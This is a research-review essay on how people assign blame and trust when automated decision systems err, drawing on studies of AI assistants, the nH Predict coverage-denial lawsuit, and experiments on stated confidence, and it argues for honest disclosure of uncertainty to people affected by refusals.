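Even a simple warning system can get some of the blame if people know it uses AI. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) gave 746 people a story about a driver with an AI assistant. The story varied in whether the assistant was active or inactive, whether it communicated by voice or steering-wheel vibrations, and whether the driver crashed or avoided a crash. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible.

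After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points lower and the assistant 47 points higher if the assistant had been active, but they still rated the driver 68 points higher than the assistant. When the driver avoided the crash, the active assistant's rating was 86 points higher than after a crash, and about the same as the driver's. This is an outcome bias, since people judged the assistant's part differently depending on the outcome. Whether the assistant used voice or vibration made no difference, and participants described it as a tool throughout.

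In a follow-up, 194 people read an account of the crash that did not mention AI. They rated the warning device no more responsible when it was active. The driver's rating fell by 17 points, but the drop was not statistically significant in the main test.

Longin and colleagues found that a driver was held less responsible when using an active AI assistant than when in effect driving alone. Nyilasy and colleagues found that a bank employee was held more responsible when working with an AI partner than with a human one. Because the comparisons differ, these results don't necessarily conflict. Both fit if working with an AI reduces a person's blame, but by less than working with a human colleague does.

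People also blame an AI more when they think it has a mind. In the first of three studies by Joo, 180 people read scenarios based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility, in percentages, among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of mind they saw in the AI, on a seven-point scale, people on average assigned about 4 percentage points more responsibility to the AI and 3 fewer to the company.

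In the second study, Joo gave some of the 163 participants an AI with a name, a height, hobbies and a dog. They blamed it about 0.7 points more on a seven-point scale than other participants blamed an AI without these details. This time participants rated each party separately, and the added details did not reduce blame for the company. A third study, with 101 people, again had participants divide the blame by percentage. The AI's share rose and the company's fell, but both results only just passed a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test. In all three studies, participants blamed the AI less than they blamed the human parties.

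The choice of measure probably explains why the company sometimes seemed to benefit. Suppose claimants rate their blame of the housing agency at 6 out of 7 and of the agent at 2, which gives the agency 75% of the total. The agency then names the agent "Sam" and gives it a cheerful manner. After the next mistake, claimants rate their blame of Sam at 4 and of the agency still at 6. The agency's share has fallen to 60%, although claimants blame it as much as before. This would also fit Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's finding that human traits in an algorithm made consumers less forgiving. An operator that uses a friendly persona to deflect blame may increase the total blame.

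### Why people can blame a machine less and still stop using it

Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's main finding was that a brand suffers less when an algorithm causes harm than when a person does. This is compatible with the experiments in which people gave up on an algorithm after seeing it err, because people can think an algorithm is not at fault for an error and still stop relying on it if they expect it to err again. That is how the housing claimant could forgive the agent and still not trust it.

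The two kinds of study also measured different things. In one, consumers judged a company whose algorithm had failed. In the other, the participants who abandoned an algorithm were choosing the forecaster they thought would earn them more money, not judging who was at fault. An operator could therefore keep its reputation fairly intact after a scandal even if its own staff stop using the system.

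*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 468 effect sizes from 146 studies that compared artificial partners with human partners who performed equally well. People attributed clearly less responsibility to the artificial partners. Trust in the two did not differ significantly, though the evidence of no difference was stronger for behaviour than for questionnaire answers. This supports measuring responsibility and trust separately, because they can diverge. Most of the interactions did not centre on a harmful mistake, however, so the review does not show how far the two would diverge after a wrongful refusal.

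### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth raises the same questions for people with real losses. The plaintiffs allege that the companies used an AI program called nH Predict to deny cover for care, in breach of their insurance agreements. The case concerns Medicare Advantage plans, the private health insurance that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) calls it a "putative class action", meaning that the court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs can represent everyone in their position.

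The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. Potter explains that nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing them with about six million others. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. Killoran and Park (2026) report in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that the company maintains that the program was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

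The 90% error rate that many reports attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which bases it on the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both numbers are right, then out of 10,000 denials, 20 led to an appeal and 18 of those succeeded. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 were wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high. But the low number of appeals doesn't show that the other denials were right, since many of these patients were old and ill.

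The case has moved slowly. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* records that in February 2025 a judge allowed part of it to continue. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the surviving claims depend on the plan documents, which stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In September 2025, the court refused to let UnitedHealth limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases.

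In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents. Law360 reports that they include records of whether the program was designed to override doctors' judgement. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* calls the order a sign that such cases are gaining traction. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for expert evidence and class certification. In August, *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposed UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally bars damages based on prices that a regulator has accepted. Neither of the court's orders decides whether nH Predict denied anyone care, or whether any denial was wrong.

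Much of the dispute is about whether human reviewers or the program controlled the decisions. UnitedHealth can argue that it kept its promise to patients if the reviewers really decided, even if some of their decisions were poor, but not if they merely followed the program. Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected number of days, and reports that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is accurate, the reviewers could override the program but were not free to do so whenever they disagreed with it. People who blamed them for the denials, as participants blamed owners of cars with a manual mode, would be overlooking how little choice they had.

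Killoran and Park use the case to argue that operators should study whom and what people blame. They accept that software cannot be morally responsible, and that saying "the algorithm did it" can shield the executives who chose to use it. But complaints about an algorithm can help locate the failure. "I don't know how it works" points to poor explanation, "I couldn't change what it decided" to a lack of human oversight, and "it should never allow that to happen" to a breach of basic standards. Killoran and Park wrote an opinion article and do not test whether sorting complaints this way leads to better repairs. The housing agency could easily try it, since it already receives the complaints.

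### Whether stating doubt moves the blame

An operator could protect itself by using a system's expressed doubt as evidence against the person who acted on its answer. Suppose the housing agent marks the £2,000 refusal "55% certain" and the caseworker approves it. When the error comes to light, the agency can point out that the caseworker had been warned.

None of these experiments varied how sure the machine sounded, so the prediction that people would blame a person more if the machine had expressed doubt is an inference. It is based partly on the theory that people blame those who could have foreseen a harm, and partly on the override studies, in which people blamed a person more for having a chance to prevent it. But a stated doubt gives a person knowledge rather than the control an override provides, so it may not have the same effect. Longin and colleagues considered whether better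 information makes a driver more responsible, and found that drivers with an active assistant received less blame. However, their assistant gave information about the road, not about its own reliability.

With those reservations, a hesitant mistake will probably bring the caseworker more blame than a confident one. Hindsight is likely to make this worse. Longin and colleagues note that people tend to see past events as more predictable than they were, so even the 5% doubt in "95% certain" could look like a warning once the refusal turns out to be wrong.

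The effect on the agency is harder to predict, because a stated doubt is also a record of what the agency knew. If it sends out 1,000 refusals with a well-calibrated confidence of 55%, it should expect about 450 of them to be wrong, and it can't plausibly claim to be surprised. If its template instead prints "95% certain" on every letter, whatever the agent's internal confidence, a mistake exposes the agency for making a claim it had no grounds for. Meier and colleagues found that people assign blame when a norm is broken, and most people would probably think an unfounded claim breaks one. The caseworker, who had been told that the refusal was almost certainly right, has a better excuse.

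Whether it is fair to blame the caseworker depends on whether they could act on the doubt. They needed time to open the file, access to the tenancy agreement and permission to reverse the decision without a penalty. They also needed a warning that distinguished this case from others. A line on every screen saying "AI can make mistakes" shows that the agency foresaw errors, but it doesn't help the caseworker find one.

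Shifting blame onto the claimant is even harder to justify. She cannot override the refusal, so telling her that it was uncertain gives her a reason to appeal but no power to correct it. If she does not appeal, the agency might say that she had fair warning. It would then be expecting her to check its work when she has the least information and is £2,000 short of what she is owed. There may still be good reasons, unrelated to blame, to tell her about the doubt.

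Operators don't necessarily try to shift blame. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, asked 288 students and young professionals in Germany to imagine choosing employees for promotion or dismissal, with the option of leaving the decision to an algorithm. Participants were somewhat more inclined to hand over dismissals than promotions, but this depended heavily on whether they could test the algorithm first. Their reluctance to use an algorithm outweighed any wish to avoid blame. A real manager who feared a lawsuit might feel differently.

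Nyilasy and colleagues advise organisations to set out who can override a system, when a case must go to someone senior and how to log the system's recommendations. For the housing agency, a useful log would include the confidence shown on screen, the time the caseworker had and what happened to colleagues who had overruled the agent. If nobody has overruled a "55% certain" refusal, the agency should examine its targets before it blames the caseworker.

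## Judging what a confident tone adds to the damage

A confident mistake probably reduces trust in a system more than a hesitant one does, but the evidence is much stronger for human speakers than for machines. Experiments with people compare speakers who make the same mistake but sound more or less sure. The most relevant experiment with an AI system lacks that comparison, so some of the damage it found may have another cause. Confidence also does harm before anyone notices a mistake, because people are more likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds certain.

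### Why listeners penalise a confident speaker who is wrong

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that a speaker who sounds confident is making a commitment. If the message proves wrong, the speaker suffers for it, either directly or through a loss of reputation. This gives listeners a reason to believe confident speakers, since sounding confident while only guessing would be a foolish risk. But that reason holds only if listeners penalize confident speakers who turn out to be wrong.

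The account therefore predicts that people who follow bad advice because the speaker sounded confident will lose more trust in that speaker than people who follow it for some other reason. Suppose two neighbours tell the housing claimant to phone the agency instead of appealing. One says this will "definitely" work and the other says it "might". If it fails, she should lose more trust in the first neighbour. But if she took his advice because he used to be a housing lawyer, rather than because he sounded sure, she should lose less trust in him.

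Vullioud and colleagues tested these predictions in four experiments. In three, participants received the same advice from a confident adviser and a hesitant one. They were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but trusted the hesitant one more after learning that the advice was bad. Two of the experiments also compared confidence with competence. Participants followed the confident adviser in one case and the competent adviser in the other, and the confident adviser lost more trust when the advice failed. This result is more telling because both advisers had persuaded people and both were wrong.

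How the account applies to a machine is less clear. Nobody can fine or embarrass the housing agent, so it has nothing to lose by printing "95% certain". The agency does have something to lose, and claimants may reasonably read a number on its letter as the agency's own commitment. If the agency never faces consequences for being wrong, then on this account claimants have no reason to believe the number. They may believe it anyway, because they learned to interpret confidence from dealing with people, who usually face consequences when they are wrong.

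### When good evidence excuses the speaker

The reason for a mistake also matters. In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) asked people to rate the credibility of two witnesses to a car accident who both identified the same man as a passenger. One witness was confident about everything he said, while the other was confident about the accident and the weather but unsure about the passenger.

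In the first experiment, 108 participants learned that both witnesses had been right about the weather but had picked the wrong man. They then learned that the passenger had an identical twin, so the mistake was easy to make. In the second experiment, 109 participants learned that both witnesses had picked the right man, and then that he had had his back to them throughout, so they could not have seen his face. The ratings ran from 1 (not credible) to 6 (credible):

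| Experiment | What participants knew | Confident witness | Hesitant witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The statements only | 4.38 | 3.79 |
| First | Both picked the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 |
| First | The passenger had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 |
| Second | The statements only | 4.42 | 4.03 |
| Second | Both picked the right man | 4.79 | 4.10 |
| Second | Neither could have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 |

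The confident witness's rating fell by 1.71 points after the mistake and recovered 1.40 points with the explanation about the twin. In the second experiment, he lost credibility even though he was right, because he had no good grounds for being so sure. The hesitant witness's ratings barely changed in that experiment, so people did not penalise him for doubting something that turned out to be true. Sah et al. (2013) describe earlier witness studies with a similar pattern, in which errors badly damaged confident witnesses but did much less harm to hesitant ones.

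In the first experiment, the hesitant witness even gained a little from the mistake, probably because he had doubted only the part he got wrong. He was unsure about the passenger but sure about the weather, which he got right. A system that hedges every answer does not distinguish the answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong, so its operator should not expect the same benefit.

These ratings measure credibility, not blame, although Pozzi and Mazzarella cite earlier studies in which people also punished confident speakers more for false statements. The participants read about a court case, where evidence matters more than in most conversations.

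If claimants react in the same way, the housing agency has a poor excuse for its £2,000 refusal, because the correct tenancy date was in the file. It would have a better excuse if a landlord had sent a convincing forgery. The second experiment also suggests that the agency could lose trust over a correct refusal if the claimant found out that its template prints "95% certain" on every letter.

### Confidence in words and confidence in manner

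People do not always penalise overconfidence. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) noticed that overconfidence had damaged people's reputations in some earlier studies but not in others. They suspected that the result depended on whether people had put their confidence into words.

In their first experiment, 444 people chose one of two candidates as a partner for a game of guessing emotions from photographs of faces, with a chance to win $50. Both candidates had completed a practice round. Half of the participants read a statement from each candidate. One was confident that he had done better than the vast majority, and the other thought he had probably scored below average. The remaining participants watched short videos in which the candidates talked about their backgrounds without mentioning the practice round. One stretched his arms across the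 neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the other looked down and spoke softly. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average.

Among people who read statements, the share choosing the confident candidate fell from 68% to 40% after they learned the scores. Among those who watched videos, it barely changed, from 69% to 67%. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. Unlike a candidate who said he was excellent, one who only looked at ease made no claim that a low score could contradict.

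A later experiment with 536 participants supports this explanation. The confident candidate's body language either clearly concerned his ability at the task or reflected only his general manner. When it concerned the task, the share of participants choosing him fell from 83% to 47% after the scores came out. When it reflected only his general manner, the share fell from 77% to 63%.

The same seems to hold for advisers. In another experiment, 302 students played managers and watched two employees recommend business decisions. Each employee turned out to be right once and wrong once. Among students who heard the recommendations and read how confident each employee was, the share who thought the confident employee was better at the job fell from 71% to 42%. Among those who watched with the sound off, it fell from 73% to 56%.

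The ratings from the first experiment show that stated doubt protected the cautious candidate at least as much as stated confidence hurt the confident one. Participants rated how much they wanted each candidate as a partner, from 1 to 6:

| Candidate | Before the scores | After the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, in writing | 4.39 | 2.80 |
| Cautious, in writing | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Confident, on video | 4.12 | 2.82 |
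| Cautious, on video | 3.07 | 2.45 |

The two confident candidates ended up level. The cautious candidate who had written down his doubts lost nothing, while the one who had only looked doubtful lost 0.62 points. However, the written doubts also accurately predicted the candidate's score. An operator that wants credit for its system's uncertainty should have the system state it explicitly, since a vaguely tentative style may get none.

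A figure such as "95% certain" is clearly a claim, and a mistake can discredit it. It is harder to say what an assured writing style claims. None of these participants were judging software, but if people treat it as they treated the candidates, an operator could keep their trust by having its system write in a confident tone without stating a confidence level. The tone would persuade users without giving them a claim to hold the operator to. However, people may also treat the tone of a firm "You are not eligible" as a claim, because the statement is about one particular decision.

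### Forecasts that admit uncertainty

Weather forecasts are closer to automated decisions, because they usually come from a model. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) state their finding in their title, *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes an experiment with the same design, in which 304 students managed a town's winter roads for 120 imaginary days.

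Each day, the students read a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to spend $1,000 of an imaginary budget on salt. If they did not salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they lost $6,000. Salting was worthwhile on average when the chance of freezing was above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. Some students saw only a temperature, such as 35°F. Others also saw the chance of freezing, such as 20%. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half the days and 6.5°F on the other half.

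LeClerc calculated how much more each decision was expected to cost than the best possible one. Among students who had the accurate forecasts first, those who saw only temperatures had an average extra cost of $140 a day while the forecasts were accurate and $521 once they were not. Those who also saw percentages averaged $91 and $355. Stating the uncertainty thus reduced the damage that forecast errors did to decisions.

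Stating uncertainty did less for trust. Students who saw percentages gave the forecasts a higher average rating, 2.58 out of 5 compared with 2.14. But when the forecasts got worse, the drop in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. For students who had the inaccurate forecasts first, stated uncertainty had no significant effect on either decisions or trust. An operator therefore can't rely on it to help when a system's early forecasts are inaccurate.

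Even the effect on decisions may have little to do with how people react to errors. The forecast temperatures were the same in both halves, but the average chance of freezing rose from 25% to 36%. Students who saw the chance of freezing could tell that the risk had gone up and the others could not, so part of the benefit was better information. On days when salting was the right choice in both halves, LeClerc found that students who knew the chance of freezing salted 64% of the time when forecasts were accurate and 72% when they were not. For the other students, the share fell from 63% to 58%.

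LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, summarise three experiments in which stated uncertainty improved decisions and raised trust. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, suggests that this is because people know all forecasts are uncertain and find forecasts that state their uncertainty more plausible. LeClerc's student participants seemed to know this, because when they explained their strategies, the cut-off they most often gave for salting roads was 34°F, two degrees above freezing. Claimants have less experience of automated refusals than of weather forecasts, and may not expect a refusal to be uncertain.

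### Betting on an AI system's answers

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues directly tested how people respond to a machine's confident mistakes in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). They recruited 297 people for several versions of a betting game. Each participant saw about 60 questions, one at a time, with a simulated AI system's answer and stated confidence. The questions were fictional, so participants could not know or look up the answers, and the stated confidence was their only real clue. For each question, participants judged whether the AI's answer was right, bet up to 10¢ on their judgement, and then learned the result.

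The 39 people in the control group saw 60 normal items. Another 30 saw 10 normal items, then five confident mistakes, then 45 normal items. A further 40 saw five correct answers with low confidence in place of the confident mistakes. After the disruption, the groups differed clearly:

- The average bet was 7¢ in the control group and 5¢ in the group that saw confident mistakes.
- The control group judged 89% of answers correctly, compared with 78% in the group that saw confident mistakes.
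- Participants earned 5.2¢ per item in the control group, 4.2¢ after correct answers with low confidence, and 4.0¢ after confident mistakes.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident mistakes:

| Confident mistakes | Average bet up to item 40 | Average bet after item 40 | Correct up to item 40 | Correct after item 40 | Earnings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
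| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

The drop in bets after a single confident mistake could have been due to chance. After five or more, bets settled at about 5.5¢ and hardly recovered. But participants' judgement did recover. Those who saw nine confident mistakes were correct 72% of the time at first and 84% later. They had apparently relearned how to interpret the system's confidence but were still reluctant to bet on it. Each group had only 27 to 39 people, so small differences between rows, such as the slightly higher earnings after three mistakes than after one, mean little.

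The loss of trust also spread to other subjects. Two further groups, totaling 62 people, saw both trivia and mathematics questions, but the confident mistakes were all on one kind. Bets fell by 0.94¢ on that kind and by 0.53¢ on the other. If claimants react similarly, a housing agent that is confidently wrong about tenancy dates could lose their trust in its income calculations too.

Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the damage as long-lasting, but the whole game took an average of 6.7 minutes. They acknowledge that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect. The game can't show whether a claimant would still distrust the agent two months later.

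### What the betting game cannot separate

In the game, bets fell after five confident mistakes in a row, but five hesitant mistakes might have lowered them too. To measure how much the confidence added, the researchers would have needed another group that saw five hesitant mistakes at the same point.

About 30% of the control group's normal items were wrong, so each member saw around 18 mistakes, all with a stated confidence of 55% or less. Their bets still rose during the game. But they could see most of these mistakes coming and win money by betting that the system was wrong. The housing claimant can't do that, and a wrongful refusal costs her £2,000 however hesitant it sounds, so the control group's tolerance of hesitant mistakes is weak evidence about hers.

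Another problem is how the simulated system assigned confidence. On normal items, its stated confidence was between 45% and 85% for correct answers and between 20% and 55% for wrong ones, so answers above 55% were always right and answers below 45% were always wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these items calibrated, but in a calibrated system 40% of the answers stated at 60% confidence would be wrong, and in this one none were. The confidence scores did discriminate very well between right and wrong answers, with an AUC of about 0.96.

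Participants could therefore have been correct about 91% of the time, close to the control group's rate, by accepting every answer with a stated confidence of 45% or above. This rule failed on the confident mistakes, which had confidence levels of 70% to 100%. About half of them would also have been above 85%, a level no normal item reached. People who use a properly calibrated system see an occasional confident mistake from the start, and another one might surprise them less, so the game may overstate the damage that one confident mistake does to such a system.

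Correct answers given with low confidence also broke the rule, and they reduced earnings by 1.0¢ per item, nearly as much as the 1.2¢ for confident mistakes. Most of the lost earnings could therefore come from people no longer knowing how to read the confidence figure, rather than from the errors themselves. But bets fell less after these correct answers than after confident mistakes, so confident mistakes seem worse for trust.

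Some of the lost trust was also reasonable. By item 15, a typical participant in the group with five confident mistakes had seen about ten answers with confidence above 55%, half of them wrong, so it made sense to be careful with the next one. By the end, about 29 of 34 such answers had been right, and the caution was costing participants money.

### The harm before anyone notices

A confident mistake can do most of its harm while people still believe it. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI system's answer, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own. The system was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26% without help.

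The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points where the system's confidence was "well-calibrated" and by only 2 points where it was "miscalibrated". Every participant used the same system, and Fregosi and colleagues applied these labels to individual cases. They labelled eight puzzles calibrated because the system was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. They labelled seven miscalibrated because it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. On the other five, the system was moderately confident.

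But even a perfectly calibrated system makes some confident mistakes, and these labels would count every one of them as miscalibrated. Their result shows that people do better when a system's confidence happens to match whether it is right than when it doesn't. It does not show how much accuracy an operator would gain by improving its system's calibration.

The two sets of cases also used different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so one set may have been harder, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since participants clearly responded to the labels. The researchers measured how readily people who had been right switched to the system's wrong answer. This index was 0.46 when the system expressed high confidence and 0.14 when it expressed only slight confidence.

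Low expressed confidence also did harm. A second index measured how often people who had been wrong rejected correct advice, relative to how often they accepted it. It was 0.53 when the system expressed high confidence and 5.96 when it expressed only slight confidence. Understating a system's confidence to avoid blame can therefore leave people with wrong answers that the system could have corrected.

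Participants also rated the usefulness of the advice from 1 to 4, without learning whether it was correct. Highly confident advice averaged 2.48 and slightly confident advice 1.87. Calibrated cases averaged 2.21 and miscalibrated cases 2.09, a much smaller difference. An operator that judged its system only by user ratings would be rewarded mostly for making it sound confident.

For the housing claimant, deciding not to appeal is the equivalent of switching to a wrong answer. If she reads "95% certain" and decides she has no case, she loses £2,000 and never finds out that the agent was wrong, so she knows of no mistake to blame anyone for. High confidence could therefore reduce complaints while increasing the number of people who go without money they are owed.

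### When exaggerated confidence helps

Some evidence favours overstated confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) that making an AI system appear more confident than it was could make its users more accurate. Fregosi and colleagues attribute this to people's difficulty interpreting probabilities.

Exaggerated confidence can improve decisions when a caseworker gives good advice too little weight. Suppose the caseworker gets 60% of difficult files right alone and the agent gets 80% right, but the caseworker follows the agent only when the screen shows at least 90% confidence. If the screen shows the agent's true accuracy of 80%, the caseworker ignores the advice and gets 60% of the files right. If it shows 95%, the caseworker follows the advice and gets 80% right.

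Overstating confidence works only while the caseworker believes the number. Over 100 files marked 95%, the caseworker would expect five mistakes, but 20 would eventually come to light. If the caseworker then stopped following the agent, accuracy would fall back to 60%, and the caseworker might also start to ignore the agent on files where it really is 95% reliable. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou did not study how the effects of miscalibration develop over time, and conclude that the two results do not conflict.

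Exaggeration is therefore likely to backfire with staff who use a system every day and learn how its decisions turn out. The agency could get much of the same benefit honestly by telling caseworkers how often they and the agent are each right on difficult files.

The claimant, by contrast, may receive only one letter and never learn how often the agent is wrong. An agency could print an inflated figure on thousands of letters without many recipients finding out. Exaggeration helped people who would otherwise have ignored good advice, but that argument doesn't apply to a claimant deciding whether to challenge a refusal. If the agent's refusals are right 80% of the time, one in five people refused has a good reason to appeal, and a letter that gives the certainty as 95% would discourage them.

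## Deciding whether to tell the affected person how sure the system is

An operator should usually tell people how sure its system is if the figure is accurate and they can act on it, for example by appealing. It should leave out a figure it hasn't checked. This advice is based mostly on argument and arithmetic. Researchers don't appear to have published any experiment in which they told people how sure a machine was about a decision on their own case and then revealed that the decision was wrong, so nobody knows how telling them would affect blame or forgiveness.

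### What the figure is worth to a claimant

Suppose an appeal against the £2,000 refusal costs the claimant £120 in copies, travel and lost wages. If the refusal is wrong, an appeal corrects it 60% of the time, and if it is right, an appeal always fails. Where p is the chance that the refusal is wrong, she can expect to recover:

p × 0.6 × £2,000 = £1,200p

This exceeds the £120 cost when p is above 10%, so the appeal pays on average if the refusal is less than 90% certain to be right. Now suppose the letter gives the certainty as 95%, but a check of past cases shows that refusals like hers are right only 78% of the time:

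| Chance the refusal is right | Chance it is wrong | Expected recovery | After the £120 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (stated) | 5% | £60 | −£60 |
| 90% (break-even) | 10% | £120 | £0 |
| 78% (true) | 22% | £264 | £144 |

A claimant who believes the letter will sensibly decide not to appeal, and will be £144 worse off on average than if she had appealed. Among 1,000 claimants in her position, 220 are owed money. If all 1,000 appeal, 132 get their money back, a total of £264,000, and the appeals cost the claimants £120,000. If they all believe the letter, the agency receives no appeals and nobody gets any money back.

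An average gain may not persuade someone who can't spare £120, since even at the true figure about 87% of appeals fail. The percentage on the letter matters most to people who can't see the mistake for themselves. The claimant with the misread tenancy date can see it, so she should appeal whatever the percentage is.

The agency could also make the stated certainty matter less by making appeals cheaper. If an appeal cost £12, it would be worth making whenever the chance of error was above 1%, so even a truthful "95% certain" would not be a reason to give up.

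### Honesty and distress

The simplest argument for telling the claimant is that the agency knows something that matters to her and that she can't find out for herself. One objection is that doubt is upsetting. Doctors face the same dilemma when unsure of a diagnosis. Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, describe it as a conflict between respecting patients' autonomy, which requires informing them, and avoiding harm.

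The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, says doctors should tell patients when they are uncertain about a diagnosis. Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024), in *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, asked 36 hospital doctors to talk through uncertain cases as they would with a typical patient. The doctors varied markedly in how much doubt they acknowledged.

Cox and colleagues showed 111 members of the UK public two films of the same consultation, about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor acknowledged uncertainty in only one of them. About 64% preferred that film, although it raised worry by 1.14 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Participants' trust in the doctor, view of his competence and satisfaction did not change significantly. One participant who found the franker film more worrying still wrote, "I would always rather know the full truth".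 Others were more worried by the film that left out the uncertainty, because they wondered whether the doctor had considered cancer.

However, the franker film also gave more detail about possible illnesses and tests, and people who preferred it most often said they wanted to be better informed. Some of the 64% may have preferred it for that detail rather than for its openness about uncertainty. About three-quarters of the participants had been to university, and nobody learned that the diagnosis was wrong. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, a review, found mixed evidence on how disclosure affects patients, and Cox and colleagues cite a paediatric study that linked openly expressed uncertainty to lower trust.

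Cox and colleagues conclude that doctors should err on the side of telling patients more. Doctors who guess which patients want to know may guess wrongly and make existing inequalities worse. The same argument applies to an agency whose staff might mention doubt only to claimants who seem able to cope with it.

In one respect, the case for disclosing uncertainty is stronger when a claim is refused than when a diagnosis is reassuring. A patient told she is probably fine may be alarmed by the doubt, but a refused claimant learns that she may be owed money after all. The disclosure may also give her false hope. If refusals made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, 19 out of 20 claimants who take hope from the doubt have no valid claim.

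### What people need to contest a decision

The appeal calculation shows that a confidence figure can help people decide whether to contest a decision. But the figure doesn't help them work out what to argue, and experiments on fairness suggest that reasons and a way to appeal matter a lot.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues asked 267 people to judge a bank that had refused a loan to a fictional applicant called Kim. They varied whether Kim wanted the loan for a house or a holiday, whether the bank explained the refusal, whether Kim could contest it, and whether a bank employee checked decisions in which the algorithm had low confidence. The explanations gave the weight of each factor and described changes that would have led to approval.

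Participants who saw an explanation thought the bank had informed Kim more fairly. Participants who read that Kim could contest the refusal thought the process was fairer, whether the appeal went to a new human reviewer or back through the same system with extra information. Ratings of the process predicted overall fairness about three times as strongly as ratings of the information. The purpose of the loan did not change either effect.

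Even with an appeal, participants did not think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the type of appeal. Participants were also observers, and the decision to refuse Kim never turned out to be a mistake.

In a preliminary survey, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would want to contest. Twenty-eight mentioned the factors behind the decision or their weights, and ten mentioned the fact that AI was used at all. "78% certain" would not help the housing claimant contest either, but if the letter said "your tenancy began too late", she would know to send the tenancy agreement. If the letter has room for only the percentage or the reason, it should give the reason.

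In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) argue that explanations should support people's right to contest decisions, and should therefore cover why an organisation built its system as it did as well as the reason for a person's own result. By that standard, an agency that prints a confidence figure should also be ready to explain how it calculated the figure and why it accepted that rate of error. The paper proposes this approach but does not test it on people.

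Giving people more information may also improve how they see a system. In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) gave people different amounts of information about an automated loan decision. The amount affected how well informed people felt, and those who felt better informed also found the system more trustworthy. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), students who were told how an AI grader worked and how accurate it had been seemed more willing to comment on it. Researchers have rarely told the people affected how accurate a system was, and even here the figure was for the grader as a whole, not for each student's mark.

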